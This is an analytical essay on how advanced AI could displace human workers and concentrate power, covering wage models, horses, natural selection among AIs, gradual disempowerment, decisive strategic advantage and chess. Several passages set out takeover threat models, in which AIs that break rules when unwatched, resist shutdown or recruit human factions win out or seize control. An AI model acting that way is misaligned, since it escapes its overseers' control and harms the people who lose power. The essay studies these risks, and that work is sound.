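In *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson models an economy in which computers get steadily cheaper. While computers do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, wages fall as fast as computer prices. In his example, computer prices halve every two years, so a wage of $40 an hour would fall to $1.25 after ten years.

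Output, meanwhile, grows much faster. In the simplest version of the model,

growth rate = (t + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ),

where t is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is population growth (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (34.7%). The exponents α, β and γ show how strongly output depends on human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling every 16 years. When machines can replace workers, labour's 0.25 moves to computers. Growth becomes

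(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45% a year,

and the economy doubles every 18 months.

Hanson assumes decreasing returns, meaning that doubling every input less than doubles output. Trammell (2025) explains why this assumption matters in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If returns are constant, adding robots is like adding people, and everyone can earn as much as before as long as tools and factories grow in proportion. Trammell also answers the common question of why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. That kilowatt-hour could now produce a lot of valuable goods, so it might be expensive, and the ceiling it sets on the person's wage could be high.

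Wages could also fall with constant returns. If machines that work without people improve much faster than the tools people use, investors will put their money into those machines. People will then have less equipment to work with and produce less.

The main reason to expect decreasing returns is that nobody can manufacture more land. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula in which wages are proportional to

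A × L^(a − 1) × K^b.

A is technology, L is labour (including AI workers) and K is capital. With illustrative values of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, the remaining 0.1 belongs to land. If AI increases labour a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall to 16% of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall only to 63%. If technology also becomes 1.6 times as productive, wages return to their old level.

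Barnett thinks technology could well keep wages up for many years. But progress must eventually reach physical limits, and AI workers could keep multiplying after that. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long because people starved and labour became scarce. With AI workers, the wage floor would instead be the cost of the energy they use. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

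Restrepo is more optimistic, arguing that total wages can't be lower than before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy the move can't raise total output, so they must contribute at least as much outside the zone, and wages match contributions. Restrepo acknowledges that this proof fails if workers in the zone also need scarce land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for it. The proof also covers only total wages, so people with skills that used to be rare could lose a great deal.

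Seth Benzell gave a 71% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, when he and Andrey Fradkin discussed Restrepo's paper on their podcast *Justified Posteriors*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Barnett's two in three chance of wages below subsistence. Economic theory alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how scarce land and energy become and how long technology keeps improving.

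Workers' pay can rise even as the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. If workers get 60% of an income of 100 and later 50% of 130, their pay rises from 60 to 65. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. The data are a poor guide to full automation because they come from economies in which people did most of the work.

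In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income eventually approaches zero. Suppose five billion workers each do work that would take a computer 10^16 operations a second, or 5 × 10^25 in total. If the world's computers reached 10^28 operations a second, workers would get at most about 0.5% of all income, even if each earned more than today.

How suddenly people lose their wages depends on whether AI was limited by compute or by methods. If the methods exist but compute is scarce, companies automate a job gradually, as chips become available. If compute is plentiful and only the method is missing, wages in a job can drop as soon as AI can do the last remaining task. Until then, the workers may be earning unusually high pay because nobody else can do that task, so high pay in a partly automated job doesn't prove that the job is safe.

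### Horses and engines

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines priced out. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives the numbers. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. The decline also sped up:

| Period | Total fall | Average fall per year |
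|---|---|---|
| 1920–1940 | 44% | 3% |
| 1940–1950 | 46% | 6% |
| 1950–1958 | 57% | 10% |

Cost explains much of this. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for certain jobs. Animals remained most common on small cotton and tobacco farms, where labour was cheap and a tractor cost too much for the acreage. But by 1956, about two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

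Steam tractors were far stronger than horses but did not replace them. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes steam machines that weighed more than 30,000 pounds, got stuck in wet soil and could explode. While steam was the only alternative to animals, animal power on farms grew faster than steam power. Later engines replaced horses when they became cheaper and more practical for ordinary farm work, so a forecaster should compare the full cost per finished job for AI and for a person, as well as their abilities.

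The comparison with horses is a much weaker guide to what happens to people after they lose their work. Owners controlled the number of horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reports that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. Later, many owners sold their animals for slaughter. Between 1948 and 1958, inspected plants turned about 40% of the horses and mules that left farms into animal food. Unlike horses, people can live on savings and vote. They can own, tax or ban the machines that replace them, and they decide for themselves whether to have children.

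People can also learn new jobs, as farm workers did when tractors arrived, but that helps only while some jobs remain that AI can't do more cheaply. Smith points out on Noahpinion that horses were displaced partly because the urban land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other uses. Land and energy could become too expensive for people in the same way.

### Natural selection among AI systems

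Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AIs with traits that harm people. Evolution by natural selection doesn't require genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires three things, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems have all of them:

1. Individuals vary. Companies already adapt AI agents to different jobs and give them different goals and rules.
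2. Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, reuse their training data and imitate successful rivals.
3. Some variants spread faster than others. Customers use more copies of the systems that work best for them.

If copies inherit a trait exactly, the change in its average level in one round of copying is

Cov(w, z) ÷ (average of w),

where z is the trait and w is the number of copies each individual leaves. This is a simple case of the Price equation, a general description of evolution. Suppose half of 1,000 agents never break the law and are copied once each, and the other half break it when they won't get caught and are copied 1.2 times each. The next round has 500 law-abiding agents and 600 others. The share of lawbreakers has gone from 50% to 54.5%, and the formula gives the same change, 0.05 ÷ 1.1.

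The argument supports a conclusion about people only if we also assume that harmful traits help AIs spread and that competition prevents people from weeding those traits out. Hendrycks suggests that agents may spread because they merely seem useful, are hard to switch off, or gain resources. A company that insists on careful rules would then lose to one that doesn't.

Part of this is true almost by definition. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it, so an AI that takes over someone's job may already count, as would a tractor. The more worrying claim, that deceptive or uncontrollable AIs will beat honest ones, depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders selected for obedience, and customers can select for honesty as long as they can recognise it. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat far more often when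 the record marked it as accepted, so its spread depended partly on how well somebody had checked it.

Selection is also slower now than Hendrycks expects it to be for future AI. He thinks future AI could go through many generations within minutes, but new models still take months to train. Agents can revise their notes and instructions much more quickly, so selection may act on those first.

### How growth rates become shares

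An advantage in growth doesn't have to be large to matter. Compare two types by the ratio of their sizes, and suppose one grows 20% a month faster than the other, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.2 each month. To go from 1% to 99% of the total, it must go from 1:99 to 99:1, an increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. That takes

ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.2 ≈ 50 months.

If one type doubles relative to the other every month, it takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 2, or about 13 months.

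| Share of the total | 20% a month faster | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Start | Start |
| About 8% | 12 months | 3 months |
| About 50% | 25 months | 7 months |
| About 99% | 50 months | 13 months |

After a year of growing 20% faster, the newcomer has only an 8% share and may look unimportant, but it reaches half about a year later.

The slower type can keep growing while its share shrinks. If it grows 5% a month, it becomes more than 11 times as large over the 50 months in which its share falls from 99% to 1%. People could have far more than they do now and still control a tiny part of the economy.

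These times hold only if the advantage stays the same, and that assumption is often the weakest part of the forecast. The first customers to switch usually have the most to gain. If AI is the better choice for 70% of the work, its share will stop near 70%, however quickly it gets there.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence even if every AI did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas used to spread only through human minds.

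If AI does all this work, people are no longer needed for it. Companies that keep strict human oversight may then lose to companies that let AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Each decision to give AI more control can be reasonable by itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

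AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

Governments could correct the economy, for example by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes, and AI companies could use their profits to influence it. Oil-rich countries face a similar danger, but Norway is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

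*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts handing a task to AI, or even depending on AI, as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of reversing it. A city that lets AI run its buses but could replace the system next year has kept its power. It might not have kept it if nobody in the city still knew how to run buses, or if the AI's operator could block the replacement.

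*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. If progress stopped while AI still needed people for some essential work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. But selection among companies could continue with the AI that already existed.

### New models against old ones

Older AI systems are even less protected from displacement than people. Comparative advantage keeps a weaker worker employed when the stronger one is limited by something the weaker one doesn't need, such as compute. But two AI models can run on the same chips, so if a new model does every task better for the same amount of compute, the operator gains nothing by running the old one and can replace all its copies by loading different weights. An old model stays in use where it does acceptable work for less money, or where customers have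 built something that depends on its particular behavior.

Usage data show that customers can switch AI models quickly. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025, found that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half the use of open-weight models in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model consistently had more than about a quarter of that use. New open-weight models often reached large-scale use within weeks, and the developer MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic within three months.

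The same data show why forecasts from early growth can fail. The share of Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% in a weak week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. If that took a year, their use grew about 35% a month faster than everyone else's, and the share formula would put them at 99% after another 18 months. But Chinese models averaged 13% over the year, and open-weight models as a whole settled at roughly 30%. Closed models kept most of the work where customers wanted the highest reliability.

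Some customers also stay with a model when newer ones appear. The investment firm a16z, which worked on the study, reports in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* that a model's earliest users can be its most loyal, because it was the first to solve their problem. Later users are more likely to leave for the next model.

OpenRouter's customers are developers who chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so turnover is probably slower elsewhere. Its figures also measure when customers leave a model, which may be long before the model disappears. The owner of a closed model can switch it off to free up chips, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it.

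### Ownership, law and preference

The most common objection to both arguments is that people own the machines and decide what to deploy. In Hanson's model, people can become much richer while wages collapse, provided they keep a fixed share of all capital. Barnett notes that dividends, welfare payments or charity could support people whose wages are too low to live on.

But "people" here includes both owners and non-owners. Someone with shares in AI companies may do very well, while someone who has only their labour to sell depends on others. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that taxing AIs may discourage less work than taxing humans does. Trammell similarly thinks that full automation could lead to much more redistribution, since one reason to tolerate inequality today is that high taxes can discourage productive people from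 working. This is a good answer to the argument that people would be priced out if governments stay responsive to them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Owners can also choose to keep people in their jobs, but competition makes that expensive. A firm that pays $40 for an hour's work that its rivals get for 10 cents needs customers who will cover the difference.

Some customers will still choose people for certain jobs. *What remains scarce after AGI?*, a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes a "relational sector" of work, including art and personal services, in which human involvement resists automation. This sector could support high wages even if it were small. In Hanson's model, if labour's share falls from 25% to 5% because people do only the jobs that customers reserve for them, the economy doubles every 27 months. After 15 years, it is about 100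 times as large, and total wages are 20 times what they were.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. That is persuasive for medicine, but less so for a friend's wedding speech or a chess tournament, where the person's involvement is part of what people want. The wage ceiling doesn't apply to work that buyers value for being done by a human.

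Law can reserve other roles for people, such as judge or licensed doctor, but it doesn't always favour them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of human workers must pay social contributions and obey minimum-wage and safety rules, while using AI brings few equivalent costs.

### Scarce resources and slow adoption

Scarcity can protect people or harm them, depending on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, AI labour stays expensive and people keep the work that isn't worth spending compute on. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which suggests that cheap energy alone wouldn't make compute unlimited. A shortage of robots would protect manual workers in the same way. If land or energy is scarce, people may have to bid against machines for resources that both need.

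*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that a fixed stock of compute stays expensive only while people want more computing than it can deliver. A forecaster who relies on scarce chips to keep wages up therefore needs to show that demand will keep exceeding capacity, not only that the number of chips is finite.

Slow adoption is a stronger argument against quick displacement than against displacement itself. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a "patient" camp that expects AI to displace and assist workers gradually over several decades or longer. The decline of horses supports this view, since their numbers took almost four decades to fall by 87%. So does near-record employment among people of prime working age in 2026.

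However, slow effects early on don't guarantee slow effects later. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* summarises a paper in which Trammell argues that automation has large effects only once AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence. Suppose a job has ten tasks of 30 minutes each, and handing work to an AI and checking the result takes 20 minutes. Automating one task saves 10 minutes. Automating all ten with a single handover saves 280 minutes, 28 times as much. A company could reasonably ignore AI that does a few of the tasks, then adopt it within months once it can do all ten.

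## Judging whether one system could leave all its rivals behind

People could lose their work to thousands of competing AI systems even if none dominated the others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried about a more extreme outcome, in which one project gets so far ahead that neither people nor other AIs can compete with it. He called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes him. The project could be an AI acting for itself or a company or state that controls one.

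Bostrom argues that whether one project leaves its rivals behind depends mostly on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts only days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one begins, even if the second is only a few months behind. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

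This assumes that the rest of the world stays slow while the leader speeds up. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her own set of reading-group notes on the book, KatjaGrace points out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. If it is improving quickly at that stage, the rest of the world is probably improving about as quickly. The leader can therefore pull away only once its own work drives its progress.

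### Four months or forty

Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader, and both improve at today's pace. Then AI takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times as fast. Four months later, the rival has only just reached the point where the leader sped up. The leader has since made 40 months of progress at today's pace, so the gap has grown from four months' worth of progress to 40.

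For comparison, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 37 months later, scores 159.

What happens next depends on the rival's own acceleration:

| When and how much the rival speeds up | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months | Rival's lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, at the same moment as the leader | 4 | 4 | 12 days |
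| Tenfold, four months later | 40 | 40 | 4 months |
| Threefold, four months later | 40 | 96 | 9.6 months |
| Never | 40 | 112 | 11.2 months |

The gaps are measured in months of progress at today's pace. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. In the second row, the rival follows the leader's path four months later. The usual figure of 40 months depends on this assumption if it describes a lasting gap. If the rival speeds up at the same moment as the leader, the gap doesn't grow.

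scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. They are equal when both follow the same path. In the last row, the leader was at the rival's level about 11 months ago, but the rival needs another 112 months to reach the leader's. Published estimates of how far behind a rival is are nearly always backward-looking, so they can look reassuring just as the leader begins to pull away.

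The example also has the leader jump to ten times its old speed overnight, whereas progress speeds up gradually in the 17-month example of the feedback equation. A rival four months behind on the same path starts with software a little over half as good as the leader's. By the time the leader reaches about ten times today's pace, its software is more than 20 times as good as the rival's, but the gap is only about 20 months of progress at today's pace. The gap reaches 40 months only if the leader keeps up the faster pace for another few months.

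Ord argues that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This is right if the rival is behind because of a delay, such as the months it takes to work out what the leader did. If the rival is behind because it has less compute, and it automates its research at the same time as the leader, the gap need not widen much. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the rival is behind as well as how far.

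### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

A central question in the 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson was whether progress in one AI project would spread to others. Haggstrom (2013) describes the 730-page ebook that collects the debate. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would build a smarter AI, which would build a smarter one still, until within weeks or even hours one system could take over the world. Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software, which would transform the economy quickly but leave many parties in it.

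Yudkowsky argued that progress was already accelerating with researchers whose brains stayed the same, so it should accelerate much more if the researchers improved too. He also thought the gains would stay with the AI that made them. A change to one AI's code is unlikely to fit an AI with a different design, and would be much harder to transfer to an emulated brain and practically impossible to transfer to a living one. He wrote that in a world economy of minds, humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology.

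He also warned that there might be no time to react, comparing an AI to a ball of plutonium that has just become able to sustain a chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last, output can still double in a tenth of a second, because the roughly 1,155 generations needed are each so short. If a generation of AI takes three months, doubling at the same gain per generation would take almost 290 years. The comparison is a good warning only if AI generations become very short.

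Hanson replied that useful knowledge consists mostly of many small improvements, made by many people in many places. A project that works alone should fall behind one that trades and copies these improvements, because it has access to far fewer of them. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on new theories of his own, and preferred ideas that hundreds of economists had spent decades testing. Yudkowsky answered that past data often fit several theories that predict different futures. For example, the growth of computing power could be explained by the passage of time, by rising investment, or by the work of engineers who think at a certain speed. Only the last explanation predicts a sharp change if the engineers start to run on the chips they design.

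Hanson pointed to his 2001 growth model, which does include computer workers. Yudkowsky objected that the model makes workers cheaper but never faster. Hanson said that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that more workers can't always make up for a lack of speed, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. He seems to have been right, since estimates of how much AI speeds up research have turned out to depend heavily on the difference between having more researchers and having faster ones.

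Later events have favoured each of them on different points. Brain emulation has made far less progress than machine learning, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that this makes Hanson's position less relevant now, though his gradualism survives in a different form in Paul Christiano's work. In Hanson's favour, no AI has yet improved itself without human help. The acceleration at Anthropic came from AI helping a large staff, and Anthropic's competitors were also releasing strong models.

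Yudkowsky pointed to the AI programs of 2008, which shared very little of what they knew. Separately trained models still share very little of their weights, but they now share methods and behaviour. Most of Google's rivals use its transformer design, and one model can learn from text that another has written. This is much closer to Hanson's picture, though the companies still keep many of their best methods secret.

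### How closely rivals follow

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly show how quickly abilities spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

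That test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5% of the resampled benchmark results. If its best-estimate score has to be higher than the leader's, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI also thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on.

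The lag also differs between skills. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure cyber capabilities, so this didn't prove Amodei wrong. In October, an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. A lag in hacking may matter more for domination than a lag in the average score.

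Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close behind them. These companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Inventing better methods gives them no obvious advantage, since the leaders also have excellent researchers and enough compute to run more experiments.

Rivals can copy a leader's methods, but copying takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. The leader can also copy methods that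 its rivals publish.

Training on a leader's outputs helps followers most, because the leader has already paid to develop the abilities. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A developer can transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But student models trained this way still fall short of the original. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

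As a rough calculation, suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. A rival with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be 12 months behind. If training on the leader's outputs is worth a fourfold increase in compute, the gap shrinks to a factor of 2.5, or just under five months of progress. The fourfold figure is hypothetical, but the result is close to the lag that Epoch AI measured.

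It also shows how the leader could increase its lead without doing better research. If it kept its best model for its own staff, rivals could not train on the model's outputs, and in this example their lag would grow again, from five months towards twelve. The leader would give up revenue, but it might accept that if the model was more valuable as a researcher than as a product. Epoch AI adds that companies with more compute can run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

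The short lag of open models is good evidence that abilities have spread quickly while companies sold access to their best systems, but much weaker evidence about how quickly they would spread if one company automated its research in private. The properties that let an AI company update millions of copies at once also make a model easy to steal, since a thief who has the weights doesn't have to train the model. But the thief doesn't get the leader's chips, and the stolen copy stops improving unless the thief can develop it further.

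### Apes and Neanderthals

A gap of a few months would matter more if small differences in ability led to large differences in power. The usual evidence comes from evolution. Yudkowsky observed that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same architecture, yet only humans build computer chips. He inferred that natural selection had not run into steeply diminishing returns, because the difference between chimpanzees and humans did not require a brain a thousand times as large or a thousand times the selection pressure. By analogy, a modest improvement in an AI's design could give it an enormous advantage.

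Hanson answered that a factor of four is far from enough to show this. It is a single comparison between two species, and nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent humans are. Nor can we infer from it what the next fourfold increase would bring. The comparison does show that a large difference in power is possible without a vast difference in hardware, which is evidence against the view that AI would need thousands of times the brain's resources to surpass us.

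Neanderthals fit the argument less well than chimpanzees do. Their brains were on average at least as large as ours, though differently shaped, and it is unclear how the known genetic differences affected their thinking. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for several thousand years. Researchers have suggested competition, climate swings, disease, inbreeding and absorption into the larger human population as causes, but haven't agreed on how much each contributed. Absorption played at least a small part, since most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry roughly 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA.

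Neanderthals may have died out even if they were as intelligent as modern humans. In a model Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman published in 2017, neither species has an advantage, but modern humans keep arriving from a larger population in Africa, and random local extinctions and replacements eventually eliminate the Neanderthals. Krist Vaesen and colleagues found in 2019 that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck could have wiped out small Neanderthal populations within 10,000 years without any competition. These models show only what could have happened, but they make it hard to use the Neanderthals' extinction as proof that a slightly more intelligent species will displace its rivals.

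The timing also counts against explaining the Neanderthals' displacement by intelligence alone. Modern humans had reached the eastern Mediterranean by around 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were living there tens of thousands of years later. If our ancestors had a mental advantage, it took a very long time to become decisive. Population size and connections between groups may have mattered more, and a company with millions of AI copies would have those advantages over a smaller rival.

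### Accumulated culture

A different explanation for human power is that people build on what others have learned. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a "cultural ratchet", in which knowledge accumulates over generations so that nobody has to rediscover all of it. Their example is a grain accounting system that was in effect more intelligent than the Sumerian scribe who ran it without understanding its role in the economy.

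The history largely supports them. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and most of our power over nature dates from the last few centuries. A change in brains can't explain gains that came so much later. But chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate culture and have accumulated very little. Some difference in brains was probably necessary for culture to start accumulating, even if culture accounts for most of the progress since.

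This weakens the comparison between AI and evolution. Language models and their rivals all learn from existing written culture, so a slightly better model would not have the advantage of the first species to build knowledge across generations. To leave its rivals behind, it would need to accumulate its own knowledge faster than they could copy it. A company with automated research and good secrecy might achieve this.

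Evans and colleagues, who all work with a Google research team, go further and call the picture of a single enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that the next will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They find the same pattern inside single models. In a study of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found that the models' reasoning contained debates between perspectives that questioned and corrected each other. Amplifying this conversational style changed accuracy on hard problems, which is evidence that the debates contribute to the result. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason this way on their own.

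But whoever controls a model also controls any debate inside it. A company running 20 million copies might be a society in Evans and colleagues' sense and still act as a single competitor. Social organisation has never prevented one society from conquering another. Evans and colleagues give persuasive reasons to doubt that one mind would do all the thinking, but much weaker reasons to doubt that one owner could end up with most of the power.

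They propose guarding against that by having AI systems check each other, as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, for instance. This could work as long as the auditor is nearly as capable as the system it audits. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and out-execute the others, so an AI auditor several years behind, in today's terms, might miss what matters most.

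### When a lead is decisive

Whoever has a lead in AI research still has to turn it into power over other people. Discussions of this often mention the Spanish conquests in the Americas. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites the conquistadors, who used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others. A commenter on Grace's notes adds that this was not a fluke, because a few hundred men overthrew a large empire twice.

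Others in the same discussion object that disease killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels fought beside the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also recruit human factions, perhaps as an adviser to one side in a war, and end up in charge. That seems right, so counting only an AI's own robots would underestimate its strength. But the Spanish had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, and their opponents had none of these. The conquests therefore show what a large technological gap can do, but provide little evidence about a gap of a few months.

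The atomic bomb is a better test of whether a short lead is enough to dominate. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Commenters disagree about whether it could have. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. One commenter suggests that a government will turn down an even chance of ruling the world if the alternative is destruction, while an AI that cares only about the size of the prize might accept it.

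Economic size is another obstacle. One estimate in the discussion is that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano notes that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. The team would produce $10 trillion, less than a tenth of today's total. Another commenter replies that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could overpower the main armies or steal what others make. Christiano thinks it more likely that a government would seize the assets of a company that had become too strong. He sees one exception, in which the value of resources changes so abruptly that a company's share of the world's wealth jumps from 0.01% to 90%, which would require almost everyone else to be taken by surprise.

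Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimated how long a lead would be enough if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution but went 10 to 100 times as fast. The estimate was 3 years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years at 100 times, each equal to 30 years of progress at the older pace. On that basis, a four-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least about 90 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought the leader might keep its lead by hoarding its innovations, but the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* called one of the original paper's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered a revised version, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

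A lead could become decisive soonest where software acts directly on other software. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, for example. They also think that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and that AI might make the world more stable if it helps defenders more than attackers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if China's AI always remained nearly as good as America's, China would probably not lose its power just because the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. But a government can't be sure that the gap will stay small. If it expects to fall hopelessly behind, it has a reason to threaten or attack the leader while it still can, and the leader may then have to fight before its lead is decisive.

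## Checking what happened to people in fields where AI is already ahead

AI has caught up with the best people in a few fields, so we can check the arguments about displacement against what happened next. Board games have the longest record, and mathematics has changed most suddenly. We have the most data on ordinary jobs, but the causes of change there are the least clear.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs took 14 years to go from master strength to beating the world champion. Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached the level of a US master in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Mac Hack had first entered human tournaments in 1967, 30 years before Deep Blue's win, and played like an average competitor. Go programs improved faster. In 2012 and 2013, the best programs could beat former champions only with a head start of four stones. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee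 Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in March 2016, and won all three games against the top-ranked Ke Jie a year later.

For a while, people with computers could still beat computers alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Their skill was knowing when to trust each program. A program playing alone won a similar tournament in 2017, after years in which writers had used the 2005 result to argue that a human partner would always add something. The advantage of mixed teams therefore probably lasted 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue, though that estimate is based on a handful of online events. There is no record of a comparable period in Go.

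Chess ratings show why the partner stopped helping. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The top chess programs are rated about 800 points above the best human, who would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games against them. The comparison is loose because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other. Still, a player that far behind who overrules the program will nearly always choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and have days to think, almost every game in recent championship finals has ended in a draw.

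Professional chess did not shrink after computers overtook the best human players. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a television series brought in many newcomers. Top players have not obviously grown richer. The prize fund for the world championship match was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024.

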